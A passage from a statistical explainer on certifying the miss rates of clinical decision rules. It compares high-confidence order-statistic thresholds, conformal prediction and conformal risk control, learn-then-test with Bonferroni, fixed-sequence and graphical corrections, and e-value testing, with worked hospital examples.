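| Logistic regression (penalized) | Default | 9.4% | 42% | 3.8% |
| | Naive | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| | Umbrella | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | Default | 12.5% | 66% | 5.7% |
| | Naive | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| | Umbrella | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Default | 10.6% | 54% | 14.4% |
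| | Naive | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| | Umbrella | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

Theory predicts that the naive threshold fails about half the time when it is set on patients the model has never seen. It did far worse here because it was set on the patients used to train the model. A random forest gives very confident scores to the cases it learned from, so a threshold that misses 10% of them is far too high for new patients. This one missed more than half of the new high-risk patients.

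With the random forest's umbrella threshold, the observed miss rate exceeded the limit in 11% of splits, slightly more than δ permits. The guarantee concerns the true miss rate, but the table counts misses among the roughly 44 high-risk patients in each test set, so this excess is not evidence against the guarantee. A rule with a true miss rate of 6% would miss more than 10% of 44 patients about one time in eight. For the same reason, the 7% for logistic regression is only weak support for the guarantee. All the splits also reuse the same 498 samples, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the rules would perform at another hospital.

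Certification raised the false-alarm rate much more for some models than for others. For logistic regression, the rate rose from 3.8% to 6.5%, a modest increase given that the miss rate halved, but for naive Bayes it rose from 14% to 76%. Tied scores may explain the larger increase. Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence from all 43,827 measurements as if they were independent, which tends to push its probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. If several high-risk patients share the most reassuring score possible, the procedure cannot clear anyone. The standard error in the table implies that the false-alarm rate varied widely between splits, which would be expected if this happened in many splits but not all.

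Zhao and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in a different neuroblastoma data set of 246 patients, 56 of them high-risk. Three standard classifiers missed between 31% and 60% of the high-risk patients on average. Their own method, with a 5% limit on the miss rate, missed 3.8% but raised a false alarm for 76% of the low-risk patients.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates and colleagues start from a more general problem, in which a model returns a set of possible answers, such as all the diagnoses a doctor should still consider after seeing a brain scan. They give each mistake a loss, a number that measures how bad it is. In their illustration, the loss is 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". A single setting controls the size of the sets, and they choose it so that the average loss stays below α with confidence 1 − δ.

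For a clinical decision rule, the setting is the threshold, and the loss is 1 if the rule misses a diseased patient and 0 if it doesn't, so the average loss among diseased patients is the miss rate. The procedure starts with a threshold so low that the rule clears nobody. It raises the threshold step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence bound on the miss rate from the calibration patients, and stops at the last threshold before the bound reaches α.

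With yes-or-no misses, the appropriate bound is the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. In the 200-patient example, it is 4.5% for four misses and 5.2% for five, so the procedure stops at the fifth-lowest score, as the order-statistic method does. The two methods agree because the exact bound for r misses is below α precisely when P( Bin(n, α) ≤ r ) is below δ, which is the condition that determines r. They can differ only when that probability equals δ exactly. Hulsman proves the equivalence and shows that learn-then-test also gives the same threshold if it tests closely spaced candidates in order.

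The choice of bound matters more than the choice of method. Bates and colleagues also give bounds for errors measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of a polyp that a model fails to outline in an image. The simplest, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) to the observed rate. For 200 patients, this is 8.7 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 5% limit even with no misses. A tighter general-purpose bound in the same paper would permit three misses, while the exact binomial bound permits four. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact bound when the outcome is yes or no.

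### Why testing many thresholds costs nothing

A procedure that checks hundreds of thresholds on the same patients seems to need a correction for multiple testing. Each check has up to a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, so with enough checks, at least one might well do so. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of checks. With 100 candidate thresholds, each would have to pass at the 0.05% level, and the 200-patient hospital could allow one miss instead of four.

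The correction is unnecessary because raising the threshold can only add to the patients whom the rule clears, so the true miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Suppose the scores are continuous, and let q be the highest threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly α. Every bad threshold, meaning one whose true miss rate exceeds α, lies above q. The procedure moves upward and stops at the first failed check, so it can reach a bad threshold only by first passing the check at q. It passes that check only if the upper confidence bound at q is below the true miss rate of α, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. The procedure therefore selects a bad threshold with probability at most δ, however many thresholds the hospital tries.

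The argument holds only for a single score and a single threshold. If a hospital calibrates two models on the same diseased patients and keeps whichever clears more people, the check on either value of q could go wrong, so the chance of failure can be as high as 2δ.

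## What does standard conformal calibration promise instead?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, is now a popular way to give models distribution-free guarantees. Like the methods for high-confidence certificates, it sets the threshold at one of the calibration patients' sorted scores. But it limits the miss rate only on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital has just one of these sets, and the true miss rate exceeds the limit for almost half of them.

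### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's score into a set of plausible answers. A clinical decision rule has two possible answers, "diseased" and "healthy", so the set for a given patient may contain either one, both or neither. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) sets it out in a few steps. For a model whose score f(X) lies between 0 and 1, the steps are as follows.

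1. Train the model on some patients and keep n others for calibration.
2. Measure how badly each answer fits a patient. The misfit of "diseased" is 1 − f(X), and the misfit of "healthy" is f(X).
3. Calculate the misfit of the true answer for every calibration patient, and sort these n values from lowest to highest.
4. Take the value in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
5. For a new patient, list every answer whose misfit is at or below the cut-off.

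The list contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. Suppose n is 200 and α is 5%, so the cut-off is the 191st lowest misfit. If there are no ties, the new patient's misfit is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when ranked with those of the calibration patients. The list contains the true answer if the new patient's misfit is among the lowest 191, which has probability 191/201, or 95.02%.

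This argument requires only that patients be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change any probabilities. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are patients drawn at random without replacement from a finite register, although those draws are not independent.

### Calibrating on diseased patients alone

The 95% applies to all patients together, so it is nearly worthless as a limit on misses. If 10% of patients have the disease, a method that errs on 5% of all patients could miss half of the diseased ones. In the PECARN study, answering "healthy" for every child would be right 99.1% of the time and would miss every important brain injury. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Prediction sets that are always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one are still right 90% of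 the time.

Their remedy is class-conditional calibration, which uses a separate cut-off for each answer. The hospital sorts the misfits of the diseased calibration patients separately and uses them to set the cut-off for including "diseased" on the list. From here on, n again counts only diseased calibration patients. The same ranking argument applies because diseased patients are exchangeable among themselves whenever all the patients are. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves this for any subset defined in advance.

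The rule clears a patient when "diseased" is not on the list. A high misfit for "diseased" is a low score, so this happens when the score is below the l-th lowest score among the diseased calibration patients, where

l = α(n+1), rounded down.

A new diseased patient falls below that threshold with probability l/(n+1), which is at most α. A second threshold, set using the healthy calibration patients, limits false alarms in the same way. Together, the two thresholds can divide patients into those to clear, those to treat as diseased, and those whose list contains both answers.

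### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to errors that come in degrees. They assign each patient a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and they require that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. For a maximum of 1, the procedure picks the least cautious setting at which

n/(n+1) × (average loss in the calibration set) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

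The extra 1/(n+1) comes from assuming that the next patient has the maximum loss of 1. The left-hand side is then the average loss over n+1 patients, the n in the calibration set plus this hypothetical one.

The proof for a threshold starts with an ideal case, in which the hospital already knows the next diseased patient's score and chooses the highest threshold that misses at most a fraction α of all n+1 patients. The next patient is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so this ideal threshold misses that patient with probability at most α. In practice, the hospital doesn't know the score and counts the next patient as a miss, so the threshold it chooses is never higher than the ideal one. A lower threshold never misses more patients, so the chosen threshold also misses the next patient with probability at most α.

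When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, conformal risk control and class-conditional calibration give the same threshold. If the rule misses k of the n diseased calibration patients, the average loss is k/n, and the condition becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The largest k that satisfies it is l − 1, and a threshold at the l-th lowest score misses exactly l − 1 patients if there are no ties.

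### Two hundred diseased patients again

With 200 diseased patients and α = 5%, α(n+1) is 10.05, so conformal calibration sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and the rule misses nine calibration patients. The high-confidence method allowed only four. Choosing the threshold by observed miss rate alone would allow ten, one more than conformal calibration, and that practice failed about half the time in Tong and colleagues' simulations.

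That single miss is enough to bring the average true miss rate down from 11/201, or 5.5%, to 10/201, or 4.98%. It does much less for the chance of exceeding 5% in a particular hospital, which is

P( Bin(200, 0.05) ≤ 9 ) ≈ 45%.

For continuous scores, the true miss rate follows the same Beta law as at the high-confidence threshold, with l in place of r+1:

FNR(t̂) ~ Beta(l, n+1−l).

Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vovk with introducing this law for conformal prediction in terms of training-conditional coverage, which here means one minus the miss rate for a fixed calibration set. For the 200-patient hospital, the true miss rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, so nine in ten such hospitals would have a true miss rate between 2.7% and 7.7%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the same law for exchangeable patients,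 using the long-run fraction of future patients instead of a population probability.

Since the two methods differ only in which sorted score they select, a hospital can get a high-confidence certificate from ordinary conformal software by entering a stricter α. For 200 patients, it would enter 2.5%. Then α(n+1) is 5.025, the software returns the fifth-lowest score, and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% drops to 2.6%. In general, the hospital first finds r, the number of misses that the binomial formula permits for its real α and δ, and then enters (r+1)/(n+1), rounded up slightly so that rounding in the software doesn't reduce the number of permitted misses.

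| Diseased patients | Misses allowed by conformal calibration at 5% | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | One threshold in 20 has a true miss rate above | Misses allowed with 95% confidence | Level to enter for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 8.9% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 9 | 45% | 7.7% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 6.2% | 38 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 49% | 5.4% | 463 | 4.64% |

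Calibrating on more patients brings the true miss rate closer to 5% but makes it slightly more likely to exceed 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes because, at α = 10%, coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. To limit the miss rate, all 1,000 must be patients who have the disease.

### A test on ambulance patients

Paramedics can assess chest pain with the HEART score, which adds up points for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, or the HEAR score, which leaves out troponin. Neither is very sensitive in an ambulance. In *The Ambulance Cardiac Chest Pain Evaluation in Scotland Study*, a HEAR score of 3 or less classified 32% of 1,054 patients as low-risk, with a sensitivity of 84.9% for major cardiac events. HEART, with a troponin test at the scene, reached 87.0%. In *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital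 settings*, which covered 331 patients, the sensitivity was 91.7%, and 4.7% of the patients classified as low-risk were having a heart attack.

Garcia, Sarin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk stratification through class-conditional conformal estimation*, used class-conditional calibration to choose cut-offs for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days in such patients. They set one cut-off to limit the miss rate and another to limit the false-alarm rate. These cut-offs ruled out cardiac events better than HEART and HEAR did. Across several data sets, the limit on the false-alarm rate held 96% of the time, but the limit on the miss rate held only 77%.

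Under the Beta law, 77% does not suggest a problem such as calibration and test patients coming from different populations, even though a reader might expect a guarantee to hold nearly always. The law gives the share of calibration sets for which the true miss rate stays within the limit, shown here for α = 5% and continuous scores.

| Diseased calibration patients | Misses allowed | Share of calibration sets within the limit |
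|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 62% |
| 29 | 0 | 77% |
| 38 | 0 | 86% |
| 39 | 1 | 59% |
| 200 | 9 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 52% |

The share jumps around in small samples because misses come in whole numbers. With 38 diseased patients, the rule is not allowed to miss anyone, which is stricter than an average miss rate of 5% requires. With 39, it is allowed one miss. A share of 77% is what the theory predicts for about 29 diseased patients, but it would be better than predicted for several hundred.

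The size of the test set also matters, as it did in the neuroblastoma test. Marques gives the exact distribution of the number of misses in a finite test set, which is beta-binomial. If a threshold is calibrated on 200 diseased patients with a miss rate limit of 5%, a test set of 20 diseased patients can include one miss, and the observed miss rate stays within the limit 74% of the time. With 19 diseased patients, one miss is a rate of 5.3%, so the observed rate stays within the limit 40% of the time.

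The average guarantee alone can explain why the miss-rate limit failed in 23% of cases, and it could easily have allowed more failures. It is harder to explain why the false-alarm limit held in 96% of cases. Healthy patients usually far outnumber diseased ones, and with large calibration sets the limit should hold only slightly more than half the time. Something probably made that cut-off stricter than necessary, and tied scores would have this effect. If ties also made the miss-rate cut-off stricter, the 77% success rate could hide a problem that continuous scores would have exposed. Either way, the 77% applies only to those data sets, and another ambulance service could not rely on it as a confidence level.

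### Missed pixels and missed patients

The false negative rate in a paper on "FNR control" may not measure missed patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in their paper on conformal risk control, apply the method to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss for each image is the fraction of the polyp's pixels that the model misses, and they call the average loss the false negative rate.

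They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 10% and tested on 781 others, repeating the random split 1,000 times. The average rate was 9.87%. A model could reach that figure by leaving out about a tenth of every polyp, around the edge, which might not matter to a doctor who only needs to find it. It could also outline nine polyps in ten perfectly and miss the tenth completely. Limiting missed polyps would require a loss that is 1 whenever the model fails to detect a polyp and 0 otherwise.

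In the same experiment, the rate varied around its average with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. If it followed a bell curve, it exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of that variation comes from the choice of test images.

### Choosing between the two guarantees

The average guarantee permits a higher threshold, so the rule can clear more healthy patients. It also requires fewer diseased patients for calibration. Nineteen are enough for an average miss rate of 5%, because if the threshold is set at the lowest of their scores, the next diseased patient scores below it with probability 1/20. Certifying with 95% confidence that a rule's miss rate is at most 5% takes 59. For a rare disease, collecting the additional 40 may take several years.

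A more principled argument for the average guarantee is that if every missed diagnosis does the same amount of harm, the expected harm depends only on the average miss rate. A company that calibrates a model separately at 300 similar hospitals can expect to miss no more than 5% of diseased patients overall, even though the miss rate will exceed 5% at well over 100 of the hospitals. The excess is usually small when the calibration set is reasonably large. If the set includes 200 diseased patients, the chance that the true miss rate is above 10%, twice the limit, is only 0.4%.

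Averaging over calibration samples does not protect patients at a single hospital. The hospital calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to everyone, possibly for years. If the calibration sample was unlucky, every later patient with the disease faces a higher risk of being missed. The average guarantee is attractive for small samples, but an unlucky small sample can push the miss rate further above the limit. With 19 diseased patients, one threshold in twenty has a true miss rate above 14.6%, almost three times the limit.

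A hospital that wants to claim that its own rule has a miss rate of at most 5% needs the high-confidence guarantee. The average guarantee is easier to defend for someone responsible for many sites, or when a hospital often recalibrates its rule on new patients. Even then, there is little reason to leave out how high the true miss rate could plausibly be, because the Beta law makes that figure easy to report.

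A recent study of surgical videos suggests that the stricter guarantee can make a rule less useful, although most of the loss in usefulness had another cause. Before clipping the structures that hold the gallbladder, a surgeon should expose them well enough to identify them, a standard called the critical view of safety. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested software that watches the operation and confirms this view. A false confirmation resembles a miss because it wrongly reassures the surgeon. They set α at 10% and tested on 300 videos from 18 countries. Standard calibration falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 inadequate views that one of three experts had accepted. A high-confidence rule with δ = 10% falsely confirmed two, but the share of adequate views that it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

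The high-confidence rule also had to meet the 10% limit among these disputed videos separately, which standard calibration did not have to do. Standard calibration confirmed disputed videos at about twice the permitted rate, which would be about 27 of the 135 in the development data. An average guarantee for the disputed videos alone would allow 12, and a guarantee with 90% confidence allows 8. Most of the tightening therefore came from applying the limit separately to this difficult group, and a smaller part came from requiring 90% confidence.

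### When caution does not always reduce the error

Conformal risk control requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. A single threshold meets this requirement, but a rule with separate thresholds for two scores may not. If a hospital lists candidate pairs of thresholds in some order, the miss rate can rise and fall along the list. The false omission rate can also rise or fall as a threshold changes, because its denominator changes too.

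Without the requirement, the procedure can fail badly because it takes the first setting that looks acceptable, and if there are enough bad settings, one will look acceptable by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a formula for an artificial case in which the errors of different settings are independent. Suppose every setting has a true miss rate of 10%, except for a safe last one that clears nobody. With 200 diseased patients and α = 5%, each bad setting has only a 0.35% chance of passing. The average miss rate is 3.0% with 100 bad settings, which is within the 5% limit, but rises to 9.7% with 1,000.

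They also prove a limit that covers any such loss between 0 and 1. With m candidate settings, the average loss exceeds α by at most

√( ln(2m) / 2n ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2m) ) ),

provided that the last setting on the list has a true average loss of α or less. A user can subtract this excess from α beforehand and so restore the original limit, as long as the last setting meets the reduced level. For 100 settings, the excess is 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 patients, 5.6 points with 1,000 and 12.6 points with 200. A hospital with a 5% limit and 1,000 diseased patients would have nothing left after the subtraction. They show that the dependence on √( ln(m) / n ) is unavoidable for this procedure in the worst case, so a cleverer proof would not help much.

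Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, relies instead on stability, which measures how much the loss changes when one case leaves the calibration set. A stable procedure needs only a small correction. In a test on photographs, he used 1,000 calibration images and let the model abstain when it was unsure, aiming for 90% accuracy on the images it classified. The estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy was just under the target without it and just over with it. But the correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a proof that the estimate is reliable to future work, so a hospital that used it would give up the strict finite-sample guarantee that made conformal methods attractive. He also tested learn-then-test, which keeps a high-confidence guarantee even when the loss rises and falls, and found it generally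 more conservative than either version of his method.

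## How are rules with several adjustable settings certified?

Many rules have more than one adjustable setting. Suppose a hospital has two models for chest pain, one that reads the electrocardiogram and one that uses troponin and the patient's history. Its rule flags a patient if either score reaches its threshold and clears the patient otherwise. With ten candidate thresholds for each score, the hospital has 100 possible rules. Raising either threshold can only add misses, but raising one while lowering the other may add or remove them. The 100 rules therefore can't all be ranked in advance from fewest to most misses, so the hospital cannot simply raise a threshold until a check fails.

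Learn-then-test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025, uses hypothesis testing to certify rules with several adjustable settings. The steps are as follows.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration patients.
2. Give each setting the null hypothesis that its true miss rate exceeds α.
3. Count each setting's misses among the diseased calibration patients and turn the count into a p-value.
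4. Certify the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Use any certified setting.

A setting can be anything the hospital fixes before calibration, including the choice between several models. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if that hypothesis were true, so a low p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. Formally, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below any number u is at most u.

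### Why the hospital may pick its favorite

The correction in step 4 must limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying at least one setting whose true miss rate exceeds α. If this rate is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the certified list has a true miss rate of at most α. The hospital can therefore choose from the list by any method, and the chosen setting's true miss rate will exceed α with probability at most δ.

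The hospital can therefore compare the certified settings on its healthy calibration patients and take the one with the highest specificity. The miss-rate certificate still holds for that setting, but its specificity will tend to be lower in future patients because its lead is probably due in part to luck. Westphal and Zapf (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, warn that choosing a test or cut-off in this way leads to overestimates of accuracy that later studies often fail to reproduce.

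A looser correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad settings among those certified. It is unsuitable here because even a few bad settings are dangerous when the hospital chooses by specificity. Settings that clear too many diseased patients often clear many healthy ones too, so the bad settings may have the highest specificity.

### Which p-value to use

A rule either misses a diseased patient or doesn't, so the exact p-value for a setting with k misses among n diseased patients is

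p = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ).

If the true miss rate is above α, low counts are even less likely than this formula implies, so the p-value is valid. This p-value is the same probability that determined the permitted number of misses for a single threshold.

For errors that come in degrees between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of

exp( −n h(min(R̂, α), α) ) and e × P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ),

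where R̂ is the average loss, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The factor e, about 2.7, is the price of allowing for partial losses. For yes-or-no losses they drop it and use the exact binomial formula.

The table compares p-values for 200 diseased patients and α = 5%. The last column uses a normal approximation, which is common in diagnostic studies.

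| Misses | Exact binomial | Hoeffding-Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.44 | below 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.61 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.049 |

The simple Hoeffding p-value, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, comes from the same inequality that was too loose to certify any threshold for these 200 patients. The sample code in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates uses this p-value, with a comment that any valid p-value works, so a hospital that ran the code unchanged on these data would not certify any settings.

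The normal approximation allows too many misses. At δ = 5% it accepts six, although a rule with a true miss rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time. Westphal and Zapf found in simulations that methods based on this approximation can exceed their stated error rate in small samples, even after a correction for multiple testing. Their software pulls the estimates slightly toward 50% to avoid the undefined case.

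### The Bonferroni correction

Suppose the hospital skipped the correction and certified every setting with at most four misses. If all 100 settings had a true miss rate just above 5%, and each were tested on its own sample of 200 patients, the hospital would have a 93% chance of certifying at least one. The settings actually share the same patients, which lowers this probability by an unknown amount.

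The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of settings. The chance of at least one false certification is at most the sum of the individual chances, and therefore at most δ, no matter how strongly the tests depend on one another. With 100 settings and δ = 5%, the hospital can accept only one miss instead of four.

| Number of settings tested | Misses allowed among 200 diseased patients |
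|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 21 | 2 |
| 22 to 123 | 1 |
| 124 to 1,426 | 0 |
| More than 1,426 | No setting can pass |

Lists of settings grow quickly. In a breast cancer example from Westphal and Zapf, five models with five thresholds each gave 25 rules to evaluate on only 190 tissue samples. The table gives a reason to prune such a list with the training data first, since cutting 100 settings to the 21 most promising would double the number of misses allowed.

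Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without requiring extra assumptions. It tests the lowest p-value at δ/100, the next at δ/99, and so on, and stops at the first failure. In this example it rarely helps, because a setting with two misses can pass only after 79 others have passed.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when settings overlap. Two rules with neighboring thresholds miss mostly the same patients, so their tests tend to err together. Westphal and Zapf compare methods that estimate this overlap and relax the cut-off accordingly. One method, the pairs bootstrap, resamples whole patients to preserve the overlap. In their simulations, it kept to the stated error rate and was competitive at detecting good tests. Simulations are weaker support than the finite-sample proof behind the exact binomial test with Bonferroni, particularly when the data include few misses.

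### Testing in a fixed order

The hospital can avoid dividing δ among the settings if it fixes the order of testing in advance. Fixed-sequence testing tests each setting at the full level δ and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most δ.

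For a single score, testing thresholds from the lowest upward reproduces the order-statistic rule. A threshold passes if it misses at most r diseased patients, where r is the limit given by the binomial formula. If there are no ties, a threshold at the (r+1)-th lowest score among diseased patients misses r of them, and any higher threshold misses more and fails.

For the two-score rule, the hospital could raise both thresholds together, which gives a path of ten pairs. It could then accept four misses instead of one. This amounts to merging the two scores into one, since each patient's combined score is the first step on the path at which the rule would clear that patient. But the hospital can certify only pairs on the path. If the path raises the electrocardiogram threshold too quickly, the test stops without reaching better pairs.

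A compromise is to run several sequences of tests and divide δ among them. The hospital could fix the electrocardiogram threshold at each of its ten values and, for each value, raise the other threshold until a test fails. Each of these ten sequences gets 0.5%, which allows two misses. A hospital choosing between two models can do the same. Each model gets 2.5%, which allows three misses instead of four, and the hospital may keep whichever certified rule clears more patients.

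### Passing on unused error allowance

In graphical testing, which Bretz and colleagues developed for clinical trials, a setting's share of δ moves to other settings once it passes its test. The hospital specifies these transfers in advance as a graph. In the two-score example, it could connect the end of each sequence to the start of the next, beginning with the lowest electrocardiogram threshold. If every setting in the first sequence passes, the second sequence gains another 0.5%, and its tests can allow three misses. If every setting in the first five sequences passes, the sixth has 3%, and its tests can allow four.

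| Method | Misses allowed among 200 | Settings that it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1 | Any of the 100 |
| Ten separate sequences | 2 | Any of the 100, if all earlier ones in the sequence pass |
| Ten connected sequences | 2, rising to 4 | The same, with more allowance after each completed sequence |
| One path | 4 | Up to 10, if all earlier ones on the path pass |

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested graphical testing on a system that either rejects a photograph as unfamiliar or lists its possible labels. The system had two thresholds, with about a million candidate pairs. They calibrated on 8,000 images with δ = 10%, and in repeated random splits the chosen pair violated its limits 10% of the time. This equals the rate δ allows, so the procedure was not overly conservative even with a million candidates. A hospital with 200 diseased patients has much less room for error in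 designing its graph.

If nobody knows a good order, the hospital can use data to choose one, provided that it does not reuse those data in the tests. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe Pareto testing, which splits the calibration set in two. The hospital uses one part to find the settings with the best trade-offs and rank them by how safe they look, then tests them in that order on the other part. Splitting 200 diseased patients in half would leave 100 for testing, and a setting could miss at most one of them and still pass. This observed miss rate of 1% is twice what Bonferroni allows for 100 settings but half of what a path fixed in advance would allow.

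The miss-rate p-values use only diseased patients, who are independent of the healthy ones, so the hospital can also use the healthy calibration patients to rank its settings without invalidating the p-values. For example, it could start with the settings that clear the fewest healthy patients, which are likely to miss few diseased ones. However, the hospital cannot then use the same healthy patients to certify the specificity.

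### Certifying the miss rate and specificity together

A hospital may want a rule that misses at most 5% of diseased patients and clears at least half of the healthy ones. The null hypothesis for each setting is that at least one of these two requirements fails. For each setting, the hospital calculates a p-value for each requirement and uses the larger as the setting's p-value.

Testing both the miss rate and the specificity requires no correction for multiple testing when the larger p-value is used. Suppose a setting misses too many patients. The larger p-value can be below the cut-off only if the miss-rate p-value is also below it, and the chance of that is no greater than the cut-off. The same applies if the specificity is too low. Westphal and Zapf note that the European Medicines Agency accepts this reasoning for diagnostic studies in which sensitivity and specificity must both meet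 their targets. The reasoning extends to any number of requirements, including a separate limit on the miss rate in each of several patient groups.

Suppose the hospital has 200 diseased and 1,000 healthy calibration patients. A single setting passes if it misses at most four of the diseased patients and clears at least 527 of the healthy ones. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 settings, each setting must miss at most one diseased patient and clear at least 553 healthy ones. The correction raises the specificity requirement only slightly because there are many healthy patients. If no setting passes, the hospital lacks evidence that any setting meets both requirements, but one still might, because a good rule can fail a test on a small sample.

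Certifying one requirement does not guarantee that the other is met. In an experiment with a wireless network, Farzaneh and Simeone set limits on the average delay for two classes of traffic. When they certified only the first limit, the chosen setting exceeded the second in 83 of 100 runs, and when they certified only the second, it exceeded the first in 87. Testing both together controlled both delays.

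Diagnostic studies have traditionally avoided the multiple-testing problem by choosing one model first and then validating it in new patients. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) instead includes several candidate models in the validation study, which succeeds if at least one of them beats the comparator on both sensitivity and specificity. The study then doesn't depend on a single model that may have looked best only in development. Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder for each model to succeed, however, so the approach makes sense mainly when the leading candidates perform similarly.

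### Testing as patients arrive

The p-values above are valid when the hospital fixes the number of diseased patients in advance. If the hospital instead recalculates the p-values after every new patient and stops as soon as a setting passes, a bad setting has many chances to pass by luck.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Farzaneh and Simeone explain it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the setting is safe. After each diseased patient, the wealth is multiplied by

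1 + μ(α − L),

where L is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the bet. With α = 5% and μ = 0.5, each patient whom the rule catches raises the wealth by 2.5%, and each miss cuts it by 47.5%. If the true miss rate is above 5%, the gambler loses on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and certify the setting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. For 100 settings with a Bonferroni correction, the target is 2,000.

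This freedom requires more patients. With a bet of this size, certifying a single setting that misses none takes 122 diseased patients, whereas a test with a fixed sample size takes 59. With four misses, it may take up to 230 instead of 181. A bet of μ = 1 needs only 62 patients when there are no misses, but a single miss removes 95% of the wealth. Better strategies adjust the bet using the results so far.

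*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies the same principle to a growing calibration set, so that the guarantee holds at every sample size instead of only one. This would suit a hospital that sees a few diseased patients a month and wants to start using a rule as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

Adaptive learn-then-test also uses the wealth accumulated so far to decide which setting to test next. Farzaneh and Simeone tried it on 20 configurations of a wireless network. In about 335 trials, the method found half as many reliable configurations as random testing found in 2,000, because it concentrated on the most promising ones. A hospital would gain less from this, because once it knows a patient's scores and disease status, it can evaluate all 100 settings on that patient without collecting more data.

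E-values also let the hospital choose δ after seeing the data. If the wealth stops growing at 12, the hospital can report δ as 1/12, or about 8%. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) defines the guarantee this requires. Each false certification counts as one divided by the reported error level, and the average count must not exceed 1. The α in the title is the test's error level, called δ here, so the result does not allow a hospital to change its permitted miss rate.

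### Changing α after seeing the results

Suppose the hospital with 200 diseased patients has set its threshold at the fifth-lowest score to meet a 5% limit. It then notices that the sixth-lowest score is much higher and would clear many more healthy patients. Using that score as the threshold would miss five diseased patients, which gives an exact upper bound of 5.2% on the miss rate, so the hospital may be tempted to relax α to 5.2% and use it.

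The 95% confidence in that bound applies to a hospital that decided in advance to use the sixth-lowest score. This hospital switches only when that score happens to be unusually high, which makes the switch attractive but also raises the true miss rate. Choosing α from the results therefore favors the samples in which the bound is too low.

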